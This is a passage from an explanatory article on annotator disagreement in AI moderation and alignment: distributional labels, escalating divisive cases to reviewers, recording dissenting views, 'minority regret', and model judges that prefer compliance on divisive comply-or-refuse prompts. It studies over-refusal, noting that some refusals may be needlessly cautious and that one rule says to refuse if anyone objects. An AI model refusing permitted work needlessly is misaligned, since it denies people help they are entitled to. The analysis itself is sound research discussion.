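A majority label would treat the 40% comment as acceptable and leave it up, which is the choice with the highest expected loss. If no reviewer were available, the platform should remove it. So a distributional label can lead to a better decision than a hard label even when the action is all or nothing. But the loss assigned to each outcome is a value judgment that somebody has to make. Yadav also points out that an even split may reflect a conflict of values, with no correct answer for a reviewer to find. In that case, review transfers the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

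A platform can't ask several people about every comment, so it needs a model that predicts which ones are divisive. A model's own confidence may be a poor guide. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments and measured how well its uncertainty identified the quarter that divided people most. Its uncertainty about whether a comment was toxic scored 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5. Its uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, scored 0.75. On a smaller sample of 435 comments, the narrower questions raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.61, so the benefit depends heavily on the data.

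The model's ordinary confidence was still the better signal for reducing costs. Disagreement is greatest when people split evenly over whether a comment is toxic, but with the costs above, the better automatic action has its highest expected cost when one person in three calls the comment toxic. A platform should therefore decide whether it wants reviewers to see the most divisive comments or the ones where acting automatically has the highest expected cost.

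Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for divisive cases with a panel of five AI agents. All five used the same model but were instructed to have different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each agent decided whether to keep a post and explained why. The system compared both the votes and the explanations, looking especially for agents that gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions. Such disagreement may indicate a conflict of values, because the agents seem to understand the post the same way.

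On 1,000 posts, the method scored 0.72 at finding the quarter that people disagreed about most, compared with 0.66 for counting only how the agents' votes split. That is a useful improvement, but a platform that relied on the method would still miss many divisive posts. Wawer and Chudziak also caution that the agents may share blind spots, and that their disagreement doesn't reveal why people disagree.

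### Recording dissent beside the decision

Review only moves the decision to someone else, who must still choose one action. Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest that when only one outcome is possible, the reasoning should still include the differing views. Courts already do this when judges disagree. The majority's ruling is binding, but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions, which lawyers and judges can use to hold the court to account and to inform later cases.

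An AI developer could do something similar for contested types of request. For the game prompt, it might record that the assistant gives partial help, that 60% of annotators preferred full help to refusal, and that 15% objected to any help. The developer would also explain each position, name the person or team responsible for the rule, and say when they will reconsider it. The assistant would behave consistently, and critics could challenge a specific decision.

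Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, support this kind of record. They argue that unjustifiably suppressing disagreement is a fault in the development process, so developers should deal with it before it causes a visible failure. They recommend communicating people's justifications as well as their judgments, but a distributional label supplies only the judgments. Developers who want real dissents should ask annotators for reasons while collecting the votes, because a model could write a persuasive dissent that none of the dissenters would accept.

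A model may not even be able to predict when people will dissent. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) collected judges' votes from the European Court of Human Rights and found that models' predictions matched the distribution of votes only to a limited extent.

A published dissent is little comfort to people who lose every time. But if a developer can link votes to groups, a series of records will show whether the same group keeps losing. Xu, Santosh and Plank propose measuring "minority regret", the value a minority loses compared with a model trained for that group. In the game example, partial help means the keen group loses 2 points, the cautious group loses nothing and the opposed group loses 8. Vote shares alone would not reveal that difference. The measure also gives developers a reason to change a rule when it repeatedly gives the majority a small benefit at a large loss to the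 same minority.

### Evaluations that favour compliance

A model that follows a carefully chosen rule can still score lower when developers compare finished models. The model judge preferred the complying response in all 21 comply-or-refuse disputes that Zhang and colleagues found among WildBench's most divisive prompts. If these were a random sample of such disputes, the judge's true rate of preferring compliance would very likely be at least 87%.

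They also tested a model judge on MultiPref comparisons where people disagreed, using prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time, chose the refusal 18% of the time and called a tie in the rest. Refusals that suggested a solution won 74% of their comparisons with refusals that didn't, while refusals that clearly stated that the model couldn't comply won only 22% against those that didn't.

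This shows that the judge has a consistent preference on questions that divide people, but not that it was wrong in any particular case, since some of the refusals may have been needlessly cautious. A developer who adopts the any-objection rule, which Zhang and colleagues describe as "refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe", might find that models following it score worse. The 21 disputes make up about 2% of WildBench, so the effect on the overall score would be small. The effect could be much larger if developers used the same kind of judge to provide rewards during training.

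Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the judge from penalizing a reasonable policy, but it would leave the model's behaviour on those prompts untested. Developers could move them to a separate test that checks whether the model follows the rule they announced. On the game prompt, a model whose announced rule is to give partial help would fail if it refused or if it explained how to carry out the coup.
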